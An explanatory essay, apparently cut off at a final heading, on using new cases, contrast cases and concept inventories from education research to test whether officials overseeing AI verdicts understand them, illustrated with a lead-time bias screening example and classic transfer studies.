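# Testing understanding with new cases: what education research offers to people who must judge AI verdicts

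## What is the difference between understanding a verdict and being able to repeat it?

Education researchers test understanding with problems that a person has not seen before, because someone who has heard an answer and the reason for it can usually repeat both from memory alone. Psychologists have used new problems to get around this difficulty since at least 1901. It now also arises outside schools, because officials, doctors and managers have to decide whether to act on an AI's conclusions, sometimes in a field they never studied.

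In an invented example, a city screens people for one kind of cancer in a few districts, and an official must decide whether to extend the programme to the rest. The case for extending it is that the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis has risen from 0 to 100 per cent since screening began. The official asks an AI, which advises her not to extend the programme on the basis of that figure, because patients are being diagnosed earlier but nobody is living longer.

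In the example, 100 people will all die of this cancer at 70. Doctors find the disease at 60 with screening, rather than at 67, when symptoms appear.

| | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Age at diagnosis | 67 | 60 |
| Age at death | 70 | 70 |
| Years lived after diagnosis | 3 | 10 |
| Alive five years after diagnosis | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Deaths from the cancer | 100 | 100 |

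Years lived after diagnosis are the age at death minus the age at diagnosis, so they increase if people die later or if doctors find the disease sooner. Here only the date of diagnosis changed, and making it seven years earlier added seven years of "survival". Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias. Real figures are never this simple, but the bias does occur. The US National Cancer Institute illustrates it with a man who learns at 67 that he has lung cancer and dies at 70, and warns that people often take better survival to mean that a test saves lives.

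Senior politicians make this mistake too. When the UK announced lung cancer screening for people aged 55 to 74 with a history of smoking, the health secretary, Steve Barclay, said that catching the disease early made patients almost 20 times as likely to live another five years. Yates (2023), in *How do we know health screening programs work?*, uses the remark to introduce lead-time bias. The programme may well save lives, but the figure Barclay quoted cannot show that it does.

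Suppose two officials receive the AI's advice and, when asked to justify it, both say that earlier diagnosis raises survival without postponing death. A month later, both hear about a test that detects dementia sooner, after which patients live eleven years with the diagnosis instead of six. The first official is impressed, but the second asks how old the patients are when they die. Then a different screening programme reports fewer deaths among everyone it invited. The first official, having learned that screening figures mislead, objects. The second doesn't, because she sees that her earlier objection doesn't apply to a count of deaths.

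A *verdict* is the AI's conclusion together with its reasons, and the *overseer* is the official who must accept or reject it and who answers for the decision. The first official has *recall*, because she can repeat the answer, or the reason for it, as the AI presented it. The second has *understanding*, which means she grasps why the answer holds and shows it by using the reason correctly in new cases, including cases where it fails. Applying the reason from cancer to dementia is *transfer*, which the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) defines as the ability to extend what one has learned in one context to new contexts. The belief that anyone who lives longer after a diagnosis must be dying later is a *misconception*, a wrong idea that many people share and that leads to predictable errors.

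A person who has memorised facts can look as well taught as one who understands them if the questions test only recall. The National Research Council gives an example from biology. A student may know that arteries are thicker and more elastic than veins and carry blood away from the heart. But this memorised list is little help in working out whether an artificial artery would have to be elastic, and why, because it doesn't connect elasticity to what an artery does.

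### Understanding as a set of abilities

Many philosophers would say that the second official's understanding consists entirely of what she can do. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) distinguishes this view, that abilities constitute understanding, from the claim that abilities manifest understanding, which hardly anyone would deny.

Alison Hills defends the stronger claim in *Understanding Why* (2016). She argues that to understand why something is so, a person must be able to follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it themselves, draw the same conclusion in similar cases, and draw the right conclusion in cases that differ. The first official can do the first and, with a little paraphrasing, appear to do the second, but she fails at the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports an example from Hills about ethics. Someone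 can accept, because a person they trust said so, that giving to charity is right *because* we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion, and so be unable to use the explanation they believe.

Mathematics gives a sharper example, because a reader can check every step. One theorem is that if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 7² + 4². The school proof multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²), adds and subtracts the same term, and regroups the result as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Every line is correct, but Avigad (2026) remarks in *Mathematical Understanding* that the proof leaves the result mysterious. A second proof treats a² + b² as the "norm" of the complex number a + bi, a measure of its size, and shows that the norm of a product is the product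 of the norms. The theorem then follows in one line, and the reader can see where the squares came from.

Both proofs establish the same fact, but Avigad argues that the reader of the second also gains abilities. For him, understanding a proof includes being able to justify each step and to find that proof and others like it. He notes that a teacher asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can state and apply correctly. On this view, understanding a concept means having a set of such abilities. Which abilities belong in the set depends on the context, and an expert's set is larger than a student's.

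That looseness is useful to test writers because they must say in advance which abilities they want to test. A city official needs only those of an epidemiologist's abilities that bear on her decision. Avigad also treats some abilities as built from others, just as adding long numbers requires adding single digits and keeping track of place value. An official who gets the dementia test case wrong may not have understood lead time, or she may never have understood what a survival figure measures, and the two problems need different remedies.

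Strevens's own, narrower proposal is that a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. He imagines a biology student who has memorised the definition of "effective population", the adjusted population size that biologists put into a model to correct for its simplifications. The student can recite the definition but cannot use it in the problem sets, and on this account reciting it adds nothing to their grasp. A person's grasp depends on how accurately they tell instances from non-instances, and across how wide a variety of cases. They must do this without help from other people, so somebody who can spot lead-time bias only after a colleague has labelled it has not shown any grasp of it.

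### Understanding as something that abilities only indicate

David Bourget, a philosopher of mind, thinks that all of this confuses understanding with a sign of it. His *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* describes Tara, a twelve-year-old who reads that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She believes it, and being good at maths, she reasons with it perfectly well. Then she sees a scale drawing of the two and appreciates for the first time how big the Sun is. Her inferences have barely changed, so Bourget concludes that the improvement must be in her conscious experience. On his view, to grasp something is, roughly, to have it present in consciousness, and better reasoning is often a symptom of that.

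Bourget had argued earlier, in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2015), that skill at inference is neither necessary nor sufficient for grasping. A person who sees no colour at all could learn enough about colours to reason about them better than most sighted people, but he thinks that person would still not grasp what it is for a tomato to be red. He also has a technical objection to treating a person's grasp of a statement as the share of its consequences that they can infer. Every statement has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many, so the share would always be zero and nobody would grasp anything.

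The two views differ on how directly a test measures understanding. If understanding consists of abilities, a person working through new cases is using those abilities, and the remaining doubt is whether the cases are a fair sample. If understanding is an inner grasp, the test gives only indirect evidence of it, and the tester has to allow for people who do well without understanding and people who understand but show little of it.

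This matters less for an overseer than it first appears. A colour-blind expert who answers every question about colour correctly would be a reliable person to ask about colour. A city needs its official to decide rightly about screening programmes, including unusual ones, and that depends on her abilities whichever theory is true. The objection about infinity also loses most of its force, because only a small set of inferences matters to the decision at hand. Somebody still has to choose those inferences, though, because no formula can.

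One of Bourget's cases should still worry a tester. Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and is fully informed about the dangers, but she quits only when a colleague who also smokes develops lung cancer. Bourget says this teaches her nothing new about the risk and makes her grasp what she already believed. Similarly, an official might be able to answer every written question about lead time and still vote to extend the programme because a survivor spoke movingly at the hearing. She would pass a test made up only of questions about reasons, so at least some of the cases should require a decision.

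### Why the cases have to be new

Teachers had a working rule for telling understanding from repetition well before philosophers took up the question. In 1956 Benjamin Bloom and a group of fellow examiners published the *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*, a handbook that sorts what schools test into levels. Knowledge, meaning mostly recall, is at the bottom, and *application* is two levels higher. Grant Wiggins, writing for the consultancy Authentic Education, quotes the handbook's central passages on testing application. The situations must be "new to the student", or at least contain elements that were absent when the student learned the principle, and the student must pick the right principle without a prompt. A problem that contains clues to its solution does not test application.

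The ban on clues is easy to break by accident. If a question begins "Bearing in mind lead-time bias, ...", the official no longer has to notice that lead time is the issue, which was the hard part. Textbooks give a similar clue when they put exercises at the end of the chapter that explains the method. The National Research Council warns that students who rely on such clues can wrongly believe that they know when to use what they have learned.

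The words "to the student" matter because whether a case is new depends on who is answering. An epidemiologist who has taught lead-time bias for years would answer the question about the dementia test from memory, while the official, seeing it for the first time, would have to work it out. If she were asked the same question again next month, it would test her recall too. So the tester has to know something about what the person has already seen, which is hard to establish if that person has spent an afternoon asking an AI for more examples.

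A case can also look new but require nothing beyond what the person was taught. Wiggins repeats a story about a physics student who had practised on cannonballs shot into the air and then complained that an exam question about balls dropped down shafts was unfair, because the class had never studied "hole problems", although the physics was the same. He also describes a Massachusetts English test in which pupils had to classify a 17-paragraph piece of writing. Only 31 per cent chose "essay", and some told reporters that it could not be one because it did not have five paragraphs. These are anecdotes, and the second probably reflects how schools drilled the five-paragraph form as much as what the pupils could have understood. But they do show how people can fail on an unfamiliar case when they have mistaken a surface feature of their practice examples for the principle.

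### Why AI verdicts raise the question

A pupil who repeats a reason in class has at least had to listen and remember it for a few weeks. The overseer of an AI verdict does not have to do even that. The AI gives her a conclusion and a fluent reason together, and she can paste the reason into her report to the council. If a councillor asks why she turned the programme down, she can give a good answer, but it does not show whether she could have told a sound verdict from an unsound one.

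She also cannot safely rely on her feeling of having understood, because a fluent reason for the wrong verdict might have satisfied her just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a warning by the philosopher of science Carl Hempel that a poor explanation can relieve a person's puzzlement as well as a good one.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass between people the way knowledge does. I can let you know that the train leaves at 4:15 by saying so, but a teacher who explains diabetes well may leave her students able only to repeat her words. Stephen Grimm replies that understanding sometimes passes easily. If you ask why I am late and I say "traffic", you understand. His example works because the listener already knows about roads, cars and rush hours,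 and can work out the rest from one word. An official who has never thought about how doctors count survival has much less to connect "lead-time bias" to, however clearly the AI explains it.

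## Do new cases tell understanding from memorising?

A researcher can test whether an explanation has given people more than words to repeat by teaching a task to two groups, one with the reason and one without, and letting both practise until they do equally well. The researcher then changes the task so that the practised answer no longer works and only the reason helps. If the group with the reason does better, the two groups had learned different things, which a test of the practised task would not have shown.

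### Targets, card tricks and parallelograms

In the best-known example, described by the psychologist Charles Judd in 1908, boys threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not where it appears to be. One group heard an explanation of this and the other only practised. With the target 12 inches down, both groups did about equally well, because every boy had to learn to handle the dart and theory couldn't replace practice. The experimenters then reduced the depth to four inches. Shallow water shifts the image less, so the correction the boys had learned was now much too large. The boys who had only practised kept missing, while the others adjusted quickly.

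Textbooks have repeated this result for a century, but Judd gave no scores and did not report how many boys took part. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried something similar with 90 boys of about 14. They switched to air guns because their darts tended to bounce off the water. The target was first six inches deep, where it appeared about 3.1 inches from its true position. It was then moved to a depth of two inches, where it appeared about 1.0 inch away. A boy who kept the correction he learned at six inches would therefore miss the centre by about two inches, and a hit had to land within 0.7 inches of it.

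One group got no explanation and a second read a short account of refraction. A third read the same account plus a sentence explaining that the deeper the water, the further an object lies from its image. The table gives the average number of shots the boys needed to master each depth.

| Explanation | Six inches | Two inches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| Refraction | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Refraction and the effect of depth | 7.7 | 4.6 |

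The explanation seems to have helped, but not in the way Judd described. The boys who received it were already ahead at the first depth, and all three groups improved by about three shots at the second, so the new depth did not reveal a difference that practice had hidden. Most of the gaps between groups could easily be chance. The clearest gap, at two inches, was 1.4 shots between the group given no explanation and the group given the fullest one, with a standard error of 0.6. The extra sentence had also told the third group exactly what was about to change, which made the second depth less new to them. These results are decent evidence for teaching the reason, but much weaker evidence that only a new case can show who has grasped it.

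Card tricks separate the two groups more cleanly. In the kind that the Gestalt psychologist George Katona used in 1940, the performer deals the top card face up, moves the next to the bottom of the pack, deals the one after that face up, and so on, and the colours come out alternately red and black. With eight cards, the pack must start in the order red, red, black, red, red, black, black, black. Some of Katona's participants memorised orders like this one. Others learned to work them out, for instance by drawing eight blanks and going round the row, writing the next colour in every second empty blank.

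Memorising the order and working it out both produce a perfect trick. But if the performer must now put two cards at the bottom each time, the memorised order gives two reds, four blacks and two reds, while someone who can work out the order only has to skip two blanks instead of one. Katona found that people who had learned how the tricks worked did better on new ones than people who had memorised the solutions.

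Ernest Hilgard and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 1953 with high school students. The memorisers learned the original tricks faster, and a day later the two groups remembered them about equally well, but the students who had been taught the method did better on new tricks. The new tricks therefore revealed a difference in understanding that the recall test did not. A busy person might still prefer to memorise, since understanding took longer and helped only when the task changed.

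Another Gestalt psychologist, Max Wertheimer, compared two ways of teaching children to find the area of a parallelogram. Some learned to drop a perpendicular and apply the formula. Others saw that a triangle cut from one end fits onto the other, turning the shape into a rectangle, whose area they already knew how to find. Both groups managed ordinary parallelograms. When Wertheimer showed them odder figures, the first group said "We haven't had that yet," and only the second group could find the area.

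Wertheimer's work is closer to a classroom demonstration than to an experiment with scores, but unlike Judd's targets, it includes *contrast cases*, which resemble the original but to which the original reason does not apply. Some of Wertheimer's figures could not be made into a rectangle by moving a piece, and the children had to tell these from the solvable ones. A child who had learned "cut off a piece and move it" as one more routine would try it on these figures too.

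### Thorndike's rival explanation

Edward Thorndike would have explained such results without mentioning understanding. Around 1901, he and Robert Woodworth tested a belief then common among teachers, that hard subjects such as Latin strengthen the mind in general. In one experiment, described in Bransford and Schwartz's *Rethinking Transfer*, people practised judging the areas of rectangles, with feedback, then judged circles and triangles. Little of the improvement carried over. Thorndike concluded that learning one task improves another only as far as the two have *identical elements*. Addition helps with multiplication, for example, because part of multiplying is adding.

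People's skills can be very specific to what they have practised. The National Research Council describes a student who practised memorising strings of digits for well over a year and went from remembering about seven digits to more than 70. He used his extensive knowledge of running to do this, remembering 3591, for example, as a mile run in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about seven.

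Taken strictly, the theory makes different predictions from Judd's. Two groups of boys who have thrown the same darts into the same tank have practised the same elements, so they should do equally well at four inches even if only one group was taught about refraction. Judd would expect that group to do better, and to keep doing better when the surroundings change, as long as light still bends. The two accounts also differ about contrast cases. If transfer depends on shared elements, people should carry the old answer into any case that looks enough like the original, even when that answer is wrong.

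Judd's result counts against the strict version of Thorndike's theory, but Thorndike never quite held that version. He counted ideas of method and general principles as elements, so a defender can say that the tasks at the two depths shared the idea of refraction. This defence accounts for Judd's result but makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can list the elements two tasks share until they have seen who succeeds.

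The strict version is still useful to test writers as the mundane explanation to rule out first. If a question about the dementia test repeats the AI's own phrases about earlier diagnosis and longer survival, an official can answer correctly by matching the words. The new case therefore has to keep the structure of the original while reusing as few of its words as possible.

### What it means when someone fails

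People can also fail a new case even when they have everything they need to solve it. Psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in 1980 and 1983 with an old puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

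Before they saw the medical puzzle, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups, sends one down each road, and has them all arrive together. A reader who sees that the soldiers correspond to the rays has solved the puzzle.

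Typically, about 10 per cent of people solve the puzzle without the story and about 30 per cent solve it after reading the story. If the experimenter also tells them to use the story, about 75 per cent succeed.

Of 100 people who have read the story, around 10 would have solved the puzzle without it, and another 20 would notice that the story was relevant. A further 45 could use the story once told to, and 25 could not use it even then. These figures are rough, because they come from subtracting typical rates and nobody followed the same 100 people throughout. By this estimate, nearly two-thirds of the 70 who failed without a hint had the idea but did not notice that it applied. The hint tells people only that the story matters and contains nothing about rays or tumours, so they must already have known whatever else they used to solve the puzzle.

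A hint does make the puzzle easier in one other way, because someone who knows a particular story holds the answer can search it for a match. Real problems rarely come with that assurance. The 25 who failed even with the hint may have failed for different reasons. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides transfer into three steps. The person has to recognise that something they know is relevant, recall it accurately and then apply it. The hint takes care of the first step, and a tester can check the second by asking people to retell the story. Anyone who is given the hint and retells the story accurately but still cannot solve the puzzle must be stuck on the third.

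The review also helps explain why so many people stop at the first step. Physics novices tend to sort problems by surface features, while experts sort them by the principle that solves them. A novice sees a fortress story as a story about war, unrelated to hospitals. Gick and Holyoak's later work suggests that presenting the same idea in more than one setting can help.

The old rule against clues in test questions therefore applies only to the first attempt. A hint at that stage would keep the tester from learning whether the person can notice what is relevant on their own. After a failure, though, a hint is the easiest way to find out what went wrong.

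The participants had known the fortress story for only a few minutes. In ordinary life people mostly draw analogies from things they know well, so the experiment may make human reasoning look worse than it is. But an overseer who has just read an AI's reason, in a field she has never studied, is in much the same position as the participants. The low rates therefore probably apply better to her than to an experienced doctor.

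### How far away is the new case?

The fortress and the tumour differ in subject, but participants met both in the same room within the same hour. Researchers commonly call applying what one has learned to a similar situation *near transfer*, and applying it to a dissimilar one *far transfer*. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that a century of dispute over whether far transfer occurs went unresolved because researchers meant different things by "far". They propose describing transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what the person transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance being measured, and how much the person must remember unprompted. The other six describe how the new situation differs from the old one.

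The table applies all nine to the official who has learned about lead time. In the near case, a screening test finds kidney disease earlier and patients live longer after diagnosis. In the far case, a company wants to sell the city sensors that detect cracks in bridges after 20 years instead of 30. The bridges close after 40 years either way, but the company advertises that bridges with its sensors last twice as long after the first crack is found.

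| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A fixed check: compare the ages at death | A principle: starting a count earlier makes it longer |
| Change in performance | She gives the right answer | She approaches the problem differently |
| Memory demands | A prompt tells her which reason to use | She must notice, recall and apply it herself |
| Subject | Medicine | Engineering |
| Place | The same desk | The council chamber |
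| Time | The same afternoon | Six months later |
| Purpose | A training exercise | A real purchase |
| Company | Alone | With colleagues who want the sensors |
| Form | A written question | A talk with charts |

If she passes the near case and fails the far one, the result is hard to interpret because nine dimensions changed at once. She may know too little about bridges, have forgotten the reason by then, or not have wanted to contradict her colleagues. A tester who wants to know why she failed should change only one or two dimensions at a time.

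How much a new case should differ from the original also depends on the official's job. If she handles health programmes, she will meet the same fallacy again in medicine, but months later, unprompted and with money at stake. A useful case for her therefore has a similar subject but comes later and serves a different purpose. It doesn't need to test whether she can spot the fallacy in a bridge salesman's pitch.

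Barnett and Ceci conclude that no single number could sum up how well far transfer works. There is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but many of the most important combinations of conditions remain untested.

### Is transfer too rare to test for?

Douglas Detterman, a psychologist who studies intelligence, was more pessimistic. He argued in 1993 that most studies fail to find transfer, and that those claiming to find it use very generous criteria. In his view, nothing since Thorndike had contradicted the idea that transfer is rare and depends mostly on how similar the two situations are. He also thought the usual experiment made transfer too easy, because teaching people a principle and testing them on it straight afterwards is not very different from telling them to use it. By that argument, even the 30 per cent who used the fortress story had something close to a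 hint.

If Detterman is right, new cases are a poor test of understanding, because nearly everyone fails them, including people who understood the lesson. But part of his argument depends on defining transfer as the degree to which a person repeats a behaviour in a new situation. The first of the two officials learned to object to survival figures and then raised the same objection to a count of deaths. The second stayed silent because she saw that the objection did not fit. By Detterman's definition, the first official shows more transfer, even though she misunderstood the lesson.

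In *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005) similarly complain that the classic definition of transfer counts people as failing whenever they adapt what they learned instead of repeating it. In a study they cite, Brazilian bookmakers all handled routine bets the same way regardless of schooling, but those with more schooling were better at inventing methods for unusual bets. The study is only correlational, but it suggests the kind of benefit that a search for repeated behaviour would miss.

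#### Tests with something to learn from

Bransford and Schwartz's main reply is that in nearly all these experiments people work alone, with no books or colleagues and no chance to try something, see it fail and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz call this "sequestered problem solving", after the way courts isolate juries. They accept that it works well for measuring full expertise. For people only beginning to learn, they propose measuring "preparation for future learning", which means how well someone can learn to solve a new problem when they have something to learn from.

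In one of their examples, fifth-graders and college students had to plan how to save their state's bald eagles. Both groups' plans were poor. No college student mentioned, for instance, that young eagles can imprint on the people who feed them. Judged by the plans alone, the extra years of schooling had improved only the students' spelling. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out, the children asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles and whether today's threats were the same as the original ones. Schwartz and colleagues report that school principals who tried the task later also produced poor plans, but distrusted their own ideas and began looking things up unprompted.

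Nobody checked whether the students would have gone on to write a better plan, so it is hard to say how much good questions are worth. Schwartz's *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer* offers firmer evidence from an experiment in which eighth-graders studied density and speed, which are both ratios. One group learned the formula for density and then applied it to pictures of buses crowded with clowns. The other group got the same pictures without the formula and had to invent a measure of how crowded the buses were. When they redrew the pictures from memory a day later, both groups remembered about the same number of surface details, but the group given the formula reproduced the ratio less often.

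A few days later, all the pupils saw springs pressing against plates of different sizes and had to describe the pressure, which also requires a ratio. The pupils who had been given the formula used a ratio at only 41 per cent of the inventors' rate, even though a lecture had told them that ratios matter throughout physics. The inventors were then taught the formulas too, and both groups practised on ordinary word problems and scored the same. Two weeks later, on a new task about the stiffness of trampolines, the pupils who had started with the formula used ratios at only 36 per cent of the inventors' rate.

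These figures show the classic pattern of equal scores on familiar questions and unequal scores on new ones. The comparison somewhat favours the inventors, because the new tasks, like their lessons, involved looking at pictures and searching for a compact way to describe them. Schwartz acknowledges this and says the study was not designed to support strong claims for inventing.

He also describes a study of high school statistics in which the final exam included something to learn from. A problem near the end needed a procedure nobody had been taught. Half the students in each group found a worked example of it earlier in the exam, and in both groups more than 85 per cent could follow it. But only those who had spent the course inventing their own methods went on to use it for the later problem, a difference the exam would not have shown without the example.

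An overseer rarely works alone, so a test that allows her outside help may predict her decisions better than one that doesn't. The tester has to choose that help carefully. A table of ages at diagnosis and death would show whether she knows what to look for, but a colleague who says "that's lead-time bias" would give her the answer.

#### Who decides what counts as the same?

Joanne Lobato, who studies mathematics education, raises an objection that applies to nearly every experiment so far. The experimenter decides in advance that two problems share a structure, and also decides which method counts as transferring it. In *The Actor-Oriented Transfer Perspective and Its Contributions to Educational Research and Practice*, Lobato (2012) calls this the observer's point of view and contrasts it with the actor's, which starts from the similarities the learner sees.

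She takes an example from Miriam Bassok and Keith Holyoak, who taught ninth-graders the formulas for constant acceleration and then gave them algebra problems with the same structure, such as a tree whose trunk grows by the same amount every month. The students used the physics formulas on only 10 per cent of these problems, which the researchers counted as very little transfer. But the students solved 94 per cent of the problems correctly, using methods they knew before the experiment began.

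In Lobato's own research, students' wrong answers to a new problem still came from their lessons. Algebra students who had done well in quizzes on slope were asked about a tap that leaked 8 ounces an hour. Some gave the slope as 10 because a table showed an increase of 10 ounces, ignoring that this had taken an hour and a quarter. Lobato and her colleagues went back to the classroom videos and found that the teacher had often described slope as what a line "goes up by". The teacher meant a ratio, but the students understood it as a difference and applied that to the tap.

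A 2026 study by David Menendez, which Kaminske summarises in *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, supports her. People watched a short video about how ladybirds metamorphose, then judged whether other animals do too. They also sorted pictures of the animals by similarity. The closer someone placed an animal to the ladybird, the more likely they were to say that it metamorphoses. People often grouped the animals differently from how a biologist would, putting snakes with worms and shrimp with other sea creatures.

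The tester's standard still has to take priority when a decision has consequences. Whether a survival figure shows that screening saves lives does not depend on what the official thinks it resembles, and Lobato herself accepts the observer's view for a final assessment of what people have learned. Her argument applies to the marking and to what happens after a failure. A tester who gives credit only for the AI's own wording, or for the term "lead-time bias", will fail people like the physics students, who got the right answer in their own way. When someone gets a case wrong, asking what they thought it resembled may reveal a fault in the explanation.

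### Practising recall can help with new cases

Practising recall also helps people transfer what they have learned. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, combined 122 experiments with 10,382 participants. In each experiment, some people practised by trying to remember the material and others by going over it again, for example by rereading. Everyone then took a test that differed in some way from the practice. Those who had practised recall scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.31 to 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who practised recall would score higher than about 66 per cent of those who went over the material again.

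The benefit was among the largest for medical diagnosis and for questions that required people to apply the material or draw inferences from it. It was among the smallest for material that people had studied but never practised recalling. It also depended on how well people did in the practice tests and on whether the new question had the same answer as the practised one. When the answer is the same, some of what researchers count as transfer may be recall prompted by a different question. Pan and Rickard also found signs of publication bias. After they corrected for it, the benefit often disappeared in experiments that had none of the helpful conditions.

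The finding makes sense if transfer has three steps, because nobody can apply a reason they have forgotten. An official who tries to reconstruct the AI's argument from memory before looking at it again should have a better chance with next month's proposal. Recall is therefore reasonable practice, though a correct answer would not show that she understood the argument. Taking a recall test first may also improve her performance on the new cases, giving her an advantage over an official who goes straight to them.

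### What a pass and a fail allow one to conclude

Passing a new case is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because some people would pass without the explanation. About 30 per cent of readers solved the tumour puzzle after reading the fortress story, but about 10 per cent of people solve it without the story, so roughly a third of the successful readers probably didn't need it. The only way to find out how many people would pass anyway is to give the same case to people who never saw the explanation. If they usually pass too, passing is little evidence that anyone understood the explanation.

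People can also reach right answers by habit. In an experiment by Abraham and Edith Luchins, reported by the National Research Council, people had to measure out amounts of water with three jars. The five practice problems could all be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. Adults who had not done the practice problems all used the short method, 23 − 3. Of those who had, 74 per cent used the practised method, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3. Both methods give 20, so the answers alone would not have shown which one a person had used.

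Another problem in the series had jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The habitual method gives 42, and only 28 − 3 works. This is a contrast case, like the count of deaths in the example of the two officials. Someone who passes both a case where the reason applies and one where it does not is much less likely to be repeating a routine. Even then, the result covers only cases about as different from the original as the ones tested. An official who handles two medical examples correctly might still be misled by the bridge sensors example.

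A fail shows that the person did not use the reason in that case without help. For some purposes that is enough, because the official will have to think of the reason herself when the next proposal reaches her desk. But a fail does not show that she never understood it. To conclude that, the tester would have to give her a hint, check that she still remembers the reason, and rule out that she was missing some fact about bridges or kidneys. If she then solves the case, she does not need lead time explained again. She would benefit more from practising on cases from several settings, mixed with some where the reason does not apply.

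## How do concept inventories test for understanding?

Someone who gets a new case wrong may hold a misconception or may just not know the answer, and a tester who records only the mistake can't tell which. A *concept inventory* is a multiple-choice test of a few basic concepts, designed to separate the two. Each question, or *item*, has one right answer. The wrong options, called *distractors*, match misconceptions that researchers have found people hold, so the one a person picks is a clue to what they believe.

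The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory, which has 29 questions in everyday language about things such as thrown balls and colliding vehicles, none of which needs a calculation. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) reports that most physics professors first thought the questions too trivial to be informative, and were then shocked by how badly their own students did. According to *Using concept inventories to measure understanding* (Sands, Parker and colleagues, 2018), the later inventories in chemistry, biology, mathematics and other subjects all descend from this one.

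### Building the Force Concept Inventory

About half the questions come from an earlier test that Halloun and Hestenes built at Arizona State University and described in *The initial knowledge state of college physics students* (1985). They first had students answer, in their own words, questions about motion that were likely to bring out mistakes other researchers had reported. They then used the most common wrong answers as the distractors, or wrong options, in a multiple-choice version, instead of guessing what might confuse students. More than 1,000 college students took some version of the test over three years.

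Halloun and Hestenes next checked the test's *validity*, which is whether it measures what it is said to measure. Professors and graduate students criticised the early drafts, and 11 graduate students took the test to confirm that they all agreed on the right answers. Interviews with 22 beginners showed that they understood the questions and the options. Halloun and Hestenes also checked the answers of 31 students with A grades for mistakes that the wording might have caused, and found none.

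*Reliability* is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. The interviewed students almost always repeated their written answers and were hard to talk out of them. A standard statistic for how strongly students' results on a test's questions correlate with one another, which normally lies between 0 and 1, was 0.86 before teaching and 0.89 after. *Multiple Choice Concept Tests*, a dissertation chapter on these tests, gives 0.70 as good enough for measuring groups and 0.80 for individuals. A high value does not prove that the questions measure understanding, since results on questions that all tested vocabulary could correlate just as strongly.

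Halloun and Hestenes also drew on the interviews to classify students' wrong ideas in a companion paper, *Common sense concepts about motion* (1985). The most common was the belief that throwing a ball puts something into it that keeps it moving and gradually runs out. Medieval scholars called this *impetus*. Students didn't use the word, but one said of a moving object, "It's still got some force inside." Most students could recite Newton's laws when asked, but they usually couldn't see how the laws applied to the question in front of them. One had learned that a projectile follows a parabola but "never understood why".

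The same paper gives a good example of a new case. Before their course, 66 per cent of 478 students picked the correct curved path for a projectile. A rocket that drifts through space and then fires its engine sideways follows a similar curve, because in both cases a constant force pushes in one direction. Only 20 per cent of the students who got the projectile right also picked the right path for the rocket, so about 13 in every 100 students got both right. Most of the correct answers about the projectile therefore probably came from knowing what its path looks like.

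For the 1992 version, Hestenes worked with two high school teachers, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer. They listed 28 misconceptions in six groups, matched each group to one part of Newton's account of force, and recorded which wrong options suggested which misconception. Swackhamer then interviewed 20 pupils about their answers and found their responses so predictable that they seemed to be repeating earlier interviews. Hestenes interviewed 16 graduate students, many of whom had trouble with small words such as prepositions. The team dropped two questions because people misread them more often than not, and a wrong answer caused by misreading doesn't show whether someone understands the physics.

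### An item and its wrong answers

One question asks which forces, ignoring air resistance, act on a steel ball after a boy has thrown it straight up. The table paraphrases the five options and gives the misconception that Hestenes and colleagues link to each wrong one.

| Option | What someone who picks it probably believes |
|---|---|
| Gravity, plus an upward force that steadily weakens | The throw put a force into the ball, and it is running out |
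| An upward force that weakens until the ball reaches the top, then a downward pull that grows as it falls | The same, and also that gravity takes over only afterwards and strengthens on the way down |
| Constant gravity throughout, plus an upward force that weakens until the top | The throw put a force into the ball, and it is running out |
| Constant gravity only | (Correct) |
| Nothing in particular, because falling is what balls naturally do | Gravity is a tendency inside the object and not a force acting on it |

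In regular physics classes at Arizona high schools, 9 per cent of pupils chose the right answer before the course and 30 per cent afterwards. Many more chose the third option, 55 per cent before and 48 per cent afterwards. Even at Harvard, 32 per cent chose it after their course. Students who chose this option already knew that gravity is constant and acts all the time, so another lesson on gravity would not have helped them. They needed to give up the idea that a force is left over from the throw. A teacher who saw only that their answers were wrong would not have known this.

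Hestenes and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on a single answer, because people who understand Newton's laws occasionally slip and people who don't sometimes pick the right option. The researchers look instead for a consistent pattern across the whole test, although physicists still disagree about what the total score measures. Students can also memorise the answers to an inventory, in which case the score doesn't measure their reasoning.

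### What students turned out not to understand

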